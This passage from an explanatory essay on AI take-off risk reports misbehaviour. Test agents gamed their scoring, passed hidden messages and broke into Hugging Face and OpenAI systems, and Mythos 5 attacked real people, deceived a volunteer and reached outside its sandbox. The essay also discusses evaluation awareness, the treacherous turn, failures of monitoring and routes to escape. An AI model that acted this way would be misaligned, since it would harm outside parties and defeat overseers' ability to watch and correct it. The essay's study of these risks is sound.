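The last column can never reach 3, because the company waits two months for every six months of progress, however fast its AI works. If getting from near-human to far superhuman AI takes ten years of progress at the old pace, as in the earlier example, the company needs 20 reviews, which take 40 months even if development takes no time. A rule like this would prevent a hard take-off as long as everyone obeyed it, but companies would be tempted to make each model a bigger jump so they needed fewer reviews.

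### A late warning

Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. As Cotra summarises it, the company reaches the threshold when progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, and AI's contribution is a plausible reason for the speed-up.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August and covering the period up to 15 July, put the speed-up from AI at less than 2x. METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days after that period ended, and found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. At twice the old pace, 113 days would bring as much progress as more than seven months did before, and at ten times the old pace, as much as just over three years did.

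METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, so the delay probably did no harm this time. But an early warning is meant to give people time to prepare, and much of that time had passed before outsiders learned they might need to. Even then, it was unclear whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In the same week, the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that it already had.

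Oversight is harder because nobody can measure the pace of progress precisely. METR thought that any pace from 1.3 to 3 was possible for October. If the pace doubled once a year, it would take more than 14 months to rise from the bottom of that range to the top. A company that waited for proof before acting could therefore be about a year late.

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. By then, Anthropic already had the more capable Mythos Preview.

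Brinsa points out that a company can use a model internally to help build the next one while the public still knows only about the previous generation. A review that starts when a model goes on sale would miss this internal use. METR therefore recorded the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff.

People can also miss problems that have nothing to do with the pace of research. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were not running on the contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026, and the company took eleven months to notice. If research moved at ten times the old pace, a lapse that long would span about nine years' worth of progress.

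### When models outgrow the tests

A test can measure a model only if some of the tasks are too hard for it. If two models pass nearly every task, the test can't show whether the better one is slightly or far better. In March 2026, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval was so wide partly because the model was close to the top of the test. At the recent rate, with task length doubling every 131 days, that interval covers about 16 months of progress.

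By June, METR's hardest tasks were no longer hard enough to show the upper limit of what a new model could do. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of them, and it solved some that no public model had solved before. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and limited information from Anthropic. By August, Anthropic's own best task-based tests of automated research could also no longer distinguish between models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

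METR responded with harder tests, including some tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and some that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models are still weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe AI R&D-relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

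Good tests also take longer to make as models improve, because better models need harder tasks. METR rates a task by how long it takes people, so a tester who wants to be sure that a task takes a month has to pay somebody to work on it for a month. For the longest tasks, testers often guess instead, which makes the results less reliable.

When outside evaluators run out of their own tests, they have to rely more on the company that developed the model. METR based its conclusions about Claude Mythos 5.2 mainly on one task, which involved training a small language model quickly, and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview. METR (2026) thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. It made these observations on 23 September and published them 47 days later, on 9 November.

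### When models recognise the tests

A model might also behave differently because it has worked out that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before their release. When UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its makers intend (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

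The 96% figure alone doesn't show that the model can tell a test from real work, because that also depends on how often it suspects a test when there isn't one. If it suspected a test in 90% of ordinary jobs, its suspicion would be almost useless for telling the two apart. Good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if that rate were only 5%.

A model can also suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which translate some of a network's internal activity into a form people can read, to look for cases where awareness of a test affected something the model did. It found such cases in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave almost no indication of whether this awareness made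 the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Believing that a situation is simulated can make a model behave worse. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who were not involved in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real.

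### Behaving well until it no longer matters

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a much more worrying reason for good behaviour. Suppose training leaves an AI with a goal that its makers would reject. While the AI is weak, it does better by cooperating, because people would retrain it or switch it off if it pursued the goal openly. Once people can no longer stop it, it has no reason to cooperate, and Bostrom called this change the "treacherous turn". A long record of good behaviour would look the same whether the AI shared its makers' aims or was waiting until they couldn't stop it. People might even become more confident as the danger grew, because a cleverer AI would make fewer revealing mistakes.

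For this to happen, the AI must have goals that reach beyond its current task, understand what would get it switched off, expect a better opportunity later, and avoid giving itself away until then. Today's models often fail at the last of these. Chan and colleagues note that they sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. An AI with a careful long-term plan would try to be less obvious, so this is some evidence that current models don't have one. It is less reassuring about later models that stop making such mistakes.

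Misbehaviour could become rarer because training has improved or because models conceal it better. Anthropic and UK AISI already have a mild version of this dispute. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The possible explanations are improved training and awareness of the tests.

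Researchers could learn more by comparing how a model behaves on similar tasks when it does and doesn't suspect a test. If it behaved well only when it was suspicious, and its internal activity linked the suspicion to the good behaviour, that would support Bostrom's argument. Consistent behaviour would count against it, as would tools that reliably found bad goals researchers had planted. However, Bostrom's argument is about an AI that could get away with misbehaving, and researchers can't safely create that situation with a superhuman AI. They have to extrapolate from weaker models, and Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its own assessment, that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

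### Can AI do the checking?

The arithmetic at the start of this section assumes that a review always takes 60 days, but AI can speed up reviews as well as research. In September 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that Claude had reached the internet during tests and training. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person who spent five minutes on each would have needed about 380 working years.

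Less encouragingly, that search was needed because an earlier one had missed some relevant transcripts. In July, an AI-run search looked for transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had got into outside companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the missed transcripts, and a fourth incident dating from January, only while gathering material for an outside review by METR. The much larger search, which used AI to read everything, found nothing else as serious.

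Some of the work will probably still need people, which limits how much AI can shorten a review. Suppose people have to do a fifth of a 60-day review, because they must question staff, weigh the evidence and decide what to do. Even if AI does the rest instantly, the review takes 12 days. At ten times the old pace, the company would make four months of old-pace progress in those 12 days, as much as it makes in 60 days at today's doubled pace. In this example, AI lets oversight keep up with a fivefold increase in today's pace, but with any larger increase, oversight would fall further behind than it is now.

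AI is also weaker at some of the work that oversight most needs. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Chan and colleagues say nobody has yet worked out how to use AI reliably for oversight. They also worry that people who do less of the research will lose the expertise they need to spot problems in it. But they expect that AI could speed up safety research, which might produce better methods of oversight.

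Companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected in May. Interpretability tools may help, because they don't depend on what a model writes. Anthropic's interpretability team reported in December 2026 that some of the company's monitors for models in use are now based on such tools, though the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

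### Making development wait

People can also slow the research down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, and limits on how fast companies can go. One limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could extend the wait.

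Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using new frontier models for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of each measure. Its figures are medians from a model, and Lifland (2026) stresses in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that those for the 60-to-90-day wait are highly uncertain.

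| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait throughout the take-off | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work |
| 60 to 90 day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months until AI can do all AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all office work |

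A six-week delay gains only two or three days because the rest of the research continues. By January, Anthropic will have better methods for the training run it put off, and its existing models will have kept working. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The delay may still be worthwhile because it gives the company the full six weeks to improve its security before it has a more powerful model to protect.

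A waiting period achieves more because it applies to every round of improvement. In Ord's terms, it sets a minimum generation time, so the rounds can't keep getting shorter. But it slows progress less than the complete stop in the first table, because researchers can carry on with the previous model while they wait. Lifland's figures for the longer wait generously assume that it applies to every small improvement in a model. If it covered only big releases, a company could make many small improvements without waiting.

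How long a company or country can wait depends partly on its rivals. StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If only American companies observed the 60 to 90 day wait, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up about 30% to 80% of that 6 to 12 month lead.

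Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows, so doing so probably requires an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that careful work by companies solves most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that such work will be enough for more powerful ones.

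Governments also need time to pass a law or negotiate a treaty, and they would have very little once a hard take-off had begun. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments prepare measures in advance and put them into effect as evidence comes in. With a rule already agreed, officials would only have to decide whether a company had met the rule's conditions. They would still need to know what was happening inside the company, but Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either don't properly cover companies' use of AI in their own research or don't specify what companies have to measure.

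## Could the AI get out, and what would it gain?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called it the first real case of AI slipping out of its makers' control. The break-in is the closest thing yet to the escape in the classic story, although the agents were only trying to cheat in a test.

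### What happened at OpenAI

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well AI can attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, each in a sandbox, an isolated computer that limits what the agent can reach. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

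Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some found a way to leave messages for each other.

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that the scoring program would read the record of their work and reject any answer they got by cheating. They spent the next few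 days looking for ways to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scoring program worked.

The agents were wrong about the scoring program, which checked only the answers. They would have passed if they had submitted the answers they already had, so the attack gained them nothing.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but few held back. More than 90% of the 533 agents using the message board on 11 July, when the attack escalated, joined in. One that refused called the attack "clearly unethical". The agents that took part got into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

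Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. It reported the attack to the police before knowing the source, and announced the attack on 16 July.

OpenAI still hadn't noticed, and its agents went on to attack the company's own network, where they gained full control of a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led staff to the agents, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

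OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but OpenAI says the staff on call advised there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' heavy traffic knocked out an internal service. Security staff rebuilt it, unintentionally erasing the agents' first message board, and let the tests resume on 7 July. The agents had a new board by the next day.

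OpenAI has since isolated its tests more strictly, quarantined the weights of the research model that did most of the damage, and delayed its largest training runs. Monitors must now read the written reasoning of its more capable models during any training or test that involves tools. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong.

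OpenAI says these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI is describing the monitors as they were in August, after it had studied the incident. In July, no such monitors were running on these tests. Oversight failed mostly because nobody was watching the right place, which is an easier problem to fix than an AI too clever for people to understand.

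### Similar cases at Anthropic and UK AISI

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs in July. It found three incidents of its own, involving six of those runs, and described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. The earliest incident happened in April, about three months before anyone noticed.

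The three models behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on. Mythos 5 at first reasoned correctly that it might be on the real internet, then concluded that it wasn't. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic cautions that three cases are too few to show that newer models behave better.

UK AISI's case came a few days later. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 test runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the agents did not escape from a sandbox. The activity began on 25 July, and staff stopped it on 28 July, within about an hour of the first alert.

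Anthropic has since reported a large improvement in tests that give models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside its sandbox in 39% of these scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Part of the drop could come from newer models recognising the test.

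In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) report that recent Claude models still reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but misbehave there far less often than earlier models did. Simple measures, such as telling the model the sandbox's rules, cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96%.

A rate of 3.1% is a big improvement for a single agent but a much smaller one for a large group. If 100 agents each faced such a temptation independently, there would be about a 96% chance that at least one would give in. At OpenAI, one agent's discovery was enough, because hundreds of others could read about it. A laboratory that runs millions of AI researchers would therefore need either a far lower rate or a way to stop one agent's bad behaviour from spreading.

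### How much of the classic story came true?

| Link | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Speed | Partly matches: the agents worked day and night and found a general way to cheat within hours |
| A small gain that matters | Partly matches: the model got no better, but sharing messages made the agents much more effective |
| Compounding | Doesn't match: the agents built better tools but not a better AI |
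| One group's lead | Doesn't match: OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to have similar abilities soon |
| Oversight left behind | Matches: OpenAI took 11 days to notice the July activity, despite earlier warnings |
| Escape | Partly matches: the agents acted outside their limits, but the model stayed on OpenAI's machines |

The second link may be the most surprising, because the classic story attributes a sudden jump to a better mind, and here much of the jump came from agents having a way to pass notes to each other. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone what the group did together. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others.

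The agents didn't improve themselves, though OpenAI's training may have made their behaviour worse. OpenAI found that complex cheating and forbidden messages between agents both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training also rewarded some of the cheating. This is an ordinary failure of training, but it would be more dangerous if AI ran the training with little supervision.

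The escape was also only partial, because an agent acts through the computer in its sandbox while the model that chooses its actions runs on other machines. Even if an agent breaks out of the sandbox and attacks a company elsewhere, somebody can still stop it by ending its run. To become independent, an AI would have to get a copy of its weights onto chips its makers don't control and keep it running there. Anthropic says none of its models copied themselves out, and the attack on Hugging Face faded when the agents' runs ended.

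The agents' goals came from the tasks people had set them. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and UK AISI concluded that its agents were trying to solve the assigned challenge. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. The AI classified 97 as seeking information about the scoring program or access to it, and 66 as more broadly seeking shared equipment or login details.

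The second motive is closer to the classic story. Access and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so an AI could seek them even if it only wanted to complete its task. Some agents at OpenAI stopped working on their own tasks to gather access for the group. An AI that had to improve AI might have much more use for extra computers than one that had to pass a test.

For their investigation, Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read around 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

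### What would an AI lose by leaving?

An AI that does research in a modern laboratory has access to more chips than it could easily find anywhere else. It also has the laboratory's data, the records of past experiments, and staff who repair the machines and pay for the electricity. If it left before it was superhuman, it would have to continue improving itself without most of these resources. Its situation differs from the classic story, in which the AI is a prisoner with much to gain from freedom, as in Vinge's image of the fast thinker in a locked house.

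The table shows what would happen if an escaped AI had only a fraction of the laboratory's chips. It starts from the 3.3 million copies implied by Chan and colleagues' figures, and assumes that research effort shrinks in proportion to the number of chips and that λ, which measures how well extra effort adds up, is 0.7.

| Share of the laboratory's chips | Copies running at once | Time for a software doubling that takes the laboratory one month |
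|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.3 million | 1 month |
| 10% | 330,000 | 5 months |
| 1% | 33,000 | 25 months |
| 0.1% | 3,300 | 10.5 years |

With a tenth of the chips, the escaped AI would take five months to double its software's efficiency. If the laboratory kept up its pace, it would double its own software's efficiency five times in that time, making it 32 times as efficient as when the AI left. If λ were lower, losing chips would slow the AI less. At 0.4, an AI with 0.1% of the chips would need 16 months per doubling instead of more than ten years, but that is still too slow for a hard take-off.

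But an escaped AI could do a lot of harm without improving. Even 3,300 copies would be nearly five times the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face.

The AI could also escape and keep using the laboratory's chips. Software escapes by copying itself, so one copy could leave while the original carried on working as usual. The AI would lose the chips only if somebody found out.

### Could it find chips elsewhere?

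The usual reply is that a clever enough AI could get its own computing power by renting chips with money it earned or stole, or by taking over other people's machines, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 example. The July incidents show that AI can already break into company servers. But a large AI model needs many specialised chips with fast connections between them, and most ordinary servers don't have such chips. These chips are expensive, and their owners would probably notice a stranger using a large share of them.

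One of Anthropic's incidents gives a small example of how hard it can be for an AI to operate independently. Mythos 5 tried to open an email account but needed a phone number. It tried several ways to raise money for one, all of which failed, and eventually found a free email provider that didn't require a number. The model was trying to finish a test, not to become independent, and a more capable AI would presumably do better. But getting access to a data centre would be much harder than opening a free email account.

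An AI could also get chips by finding someone willing to run it. A rival company or government that had stolen its weights would have every reason to do that, and might give it research to work on. The AI would then have a large laboratory again, but new people would be trying to control it.

Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep operating outside their developers' computers, in lasting networks that are hard to contain. Such a network wouldn't need to improve quickly to be a serious problem. But for the escape to cause the take-off, the AI would have to gather a large part of a leading laboratory's computing power within weeks, without anyone stopping it, which seems much harder than getting out.

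### Why leave at all?

An AI that people trust with the laboratory's research may have no reason to escape, because it already has access to the chips and is helping to build its successor. Chan and colleagues warn that an AI with goals its makers would reject could "poison" the development of later models. In the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 does not need to escape, because it gets to design its own successor.

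An AI with enough control over the laboratory's computers could also escape oversight without leaving them, by running unauthorised copies of itself there.

Staying is also risky for the AI. People might notice the sabotage and retrain or replace the model. If each new model arrived within weeks, an AI with long-term goals would have little time to influence the next one, and might prefer to get a copy of itself out before it was replaced. Closer monitoring would make it riskier to stay but also harder to leave. The choice would depend on whether the AI thought people were about to catch it, and on how much it could still gain from the laboratory's chips.

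Escape is therefore not essential to a hard take-off. It mattered more in older versions of the scenario, in which the AI started on a few isolated machines and had to leave to find more computing power. Today most of that power is inside the laboratory, so an early escape would probably slow the AI's improvement. A later escape could matter a great deal because it could make the AI harder to turn off. People who realise something is wrong might still be able to turn off a superhuman AI while it runs only on its maker's chips, but once copies are running elsewhere, switching off the laboratory's machines is no longer enough.

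## How likely is the whole scenario?

If the six links in the classic story are independent, the probability of the whole story is the product of their probabilities. That is about 1.6% if each link has a 50% chance of holding, and about 26% if each has an 80% chance.

| Chance of each link | First three links (a take-off happens) | All six links |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% |
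| 90% | 73% | 53% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% |

Two people who both find every link plausible can therefore disagree widely about how likely the whole scenario is. Raising the probability of each link from 80% to 90% doubles the scenario's probability.

Multiplying the figures gives the right answer only if each is a conditional probability, meaning the probability that a link holds given that the earlier ones have held. The figure for the fifth link should therefore be the probability that people lose oversight of an AI that already works much faster than they do, has been improving at an accelerating pace for months, and has no serious rival. That is much more likely than losing oversight of today's AI.

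The links also share causes. Suppose AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard to automate, and each link has a 90% chance of holding if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. Anyone who doesn't know which is true should give each link a 50% chance when considering it alone. But the chance that all six hold is about 27%, because they mostly hold together in the easy case. The first link has a 50% chance. If it holds, the easy case becomes much more likely, and the chance of the second link rises to 82%. If each link continues to hold, the third has an 89% chance and the rest about 90% each.

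Some of the links instead make others less likely. OpenAI tightened its tests after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a partial escape in 2026 may have made a full one less likely. An alarming acceleration could also lead companies or governments to slow down.

### Two ways to misjudge a story

In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability because the invasion made the break easier to imagine. But an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break with or without an invasion.

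The classic take-off story is appealing for the same reason. An AI that becomes too capable for its guards, who still rely on security measures designed for an earlier version, is easier to picture than an unexplained escape. But each detail rules out some of the ways an escape could happen, so the detailed story has to be less likely than an escape of any kind.

The opposite error comes from dividing an event into many steps. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages. He gave Trump at most about an even chance of surviving each one, which put his overall chance at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky later used this as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fourth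 should be higher. People are also reluctant to give any step a probability of 95% or more, even when that is warranted, and they forget that an event can happen even if one of the steps doesn't.

Somebody could split each of the six links in the AI story into two parts and give each part a probability of 80%. The estimate for the whole scenario would fall from 26% to 7%, although nothing about AI had changed. One safeguard is to also estimate the whole event directly, then look for the reason if the two answers differ.

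The wording of a question can matter even more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) cites a study that asked college graduates in different ways about the risk of human extinction from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million. They gave much lower figures when they first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

### Three events that people confuse

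Many of the published probabilities concern different events, and three of these are particularly easy to mix up:

1. **Rapid acceleration.** AI makes several years' worth of progress, at the old pace, in about one year. Several companies may take part, and people may stay in charge throughout.
2. **A sudden jump.** One group's AI goes from near-human to far superhuman within weeks.
3. **A sudden jump that ends in loss of control.** This is the classic story, with or without a physical escape.

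A sudden jump is an extreme case of rapid acceleration, and only some jumps would end in loss of control. So whatever one's view of AI, rapid acceleration must be the most likely of the three events, and a jump that ends in loss of control the least likely.

Loss of control in general doesn't require a sudden jump in capability, so it has no fixed place in the order. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), Brian Tomasik wrote that an AI of merely human intelligence might take over human infrastructure by spreading copies of itself over the internet. He found this more plausible than rapid self-improvement. Chan and colleagues treat loss of control as a separate possible consequence of an intelligence explosion.

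Forecasts about dates have a similar problem: Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several dates that people confuse, including when AI takes over AI research, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and when an AI is visibly in charge. Humans could lose the ability to change the outcome well before an AI is visibly in charge.

### Estimates from before 2025

The early estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated largely without numbers. Tomasik leaned towards Yudkowsky's view until early 2014, when a friend pointed out how much computing power a human-level mind would need. He then considered a soft take-off "pretty likely", though he did not rule out a hard one. He also gave human-level AI about a 75% chance of arriving within 300 years, assuming no major disaster, which shows how distant the subject seemed.

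The best numbers from this period come from three surveys of AI researchers. The largest, in 2023, had 2,778 respondents, about 300 of whom answered each question about explosive progress. They were asked to assume that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent then gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years and 80% within 30 years. For AI vastly better than people, the median estimates were 10% and 60% over the same periods.

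The two-year figures were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although AI changed enormously in between. After the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) described explosive progress as "possible but improbable". But respondents in all three surveys gave roughly even odds that the basic argument for an intelligence explosion was right. The version they saw allowed up to five years for technological progress to become more than ten times as fast, so those odds may be consistent with a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years.

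Tom Davidson's 2023 study for Open Philanthropy estimated the length of a take-off rather than the probability of a hard one. His best guess, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, was that AI would take between one and 12 months to go from matching human professionals at nearly all intellectual work to far surpassing them. He expected human-level AI to increase the effort going into software research more than tenfold. Davidson is usually placed on the gradual side of the debate, but he already expected this last stage to be a hard take-off.

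| Who and when | Event | Time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2008 to 2016 | One small project outdoes the rest of the world | Days to months | Doubted it, in qualitative terms |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | One AI pulls far ahead of everything else | Hours or weeks | Expected it, in qualitative terms |
| Tomasik, 2014 | One project's AI rapidly becomes superintelligent | None | Less likely than a soft take-off |
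| Grace and colleagues, surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 | Explosive technological progress worldwide | Within 2 years of machines beating people at every task | 20% |
| The same surveys | AI vastly better than people | Within the same 2 years | 10% |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI goes from human level to superintelligence | No date | Takes 1 to 12 months |

The surveys have serious weaknesses. Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every *task* by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *occupation* by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. They also expected AI to take about 22 years to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, but it was doing so within three.

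That last mistake was about when AI would arrive, while the 20% and 10% figures are about what would happen afterwards, so someone can be wrong by decades about the first and still be right about the second. But researchers who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics so badly may also have underestimated how well it could do AI research.

### Estimates from 2025 and early 2026

In August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute published a small survey of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They asked whether AI progress, meaning the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms, would run at three times its 2018 to 2024 rate for any two-year period before 2029. The median specialist gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR later estimated a pace of about twice the old rate for Anthropic, which would not be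 enough.

The forecasters also answered the same question on the assumption that AI had already beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The two medians were then close, at 20.5% and 18%. So the two groups disagreed mostly about how good AI would become, and much less about whether good AI would speed up research. They still disagreed strongly about the effects on society. The specialists gave at least an 18% chance to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%.

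In a 2025 analysis for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden gave about a 60% chance that, once AI had fully automated AI research, better software alone would bring more than three years of AI progress in less than one year. They gave about a 20% chance that it would bring more than ten years of progress in that time.

Superintelligence might need an amount of progress between those two figures. Forethought quotes Ryan Greenblatt's illustration of a millionfold gain in software, which is about six years of progress by Forethought's conversion. A company that started with 30,000 AIs as good as top human experts, running at 30 times human speed, might end up with 30 million superintelligent ones running at 120 times human speed. If six years of progress is enough, the chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of full automation would be between 20% and 60%. Forethought calls the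 model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers. In a later discussion, it also accepted that its range for the limits of software was too narrow, and that a wider one would make very dramatic intelligence explosions more likely.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

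Each group has reasons to lean the way it does. People who believe in fast progress are more likely to join AI companies, which also need to impress investors. Universities reward criticism, and one interviewee said that academics who raised the subject risked looking like crackpots. The sample was also not random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and ten of those came through referrals and personal contacts. Experts at a workshop in July 2025 were similarly split. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some observers foresaw a rapid acceleration and others considered AI research tools a mundane extension of existing software.

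The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a larger panel of experts and superforecasters. Its late-2025 survey on AI research asked about signs of an explosion, such as programming scores, but not about the explosion itself. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI to score 33% on a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that this meant solving only five of 15 problems, which makes the advance less dramatic than it sounds, but it still came about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

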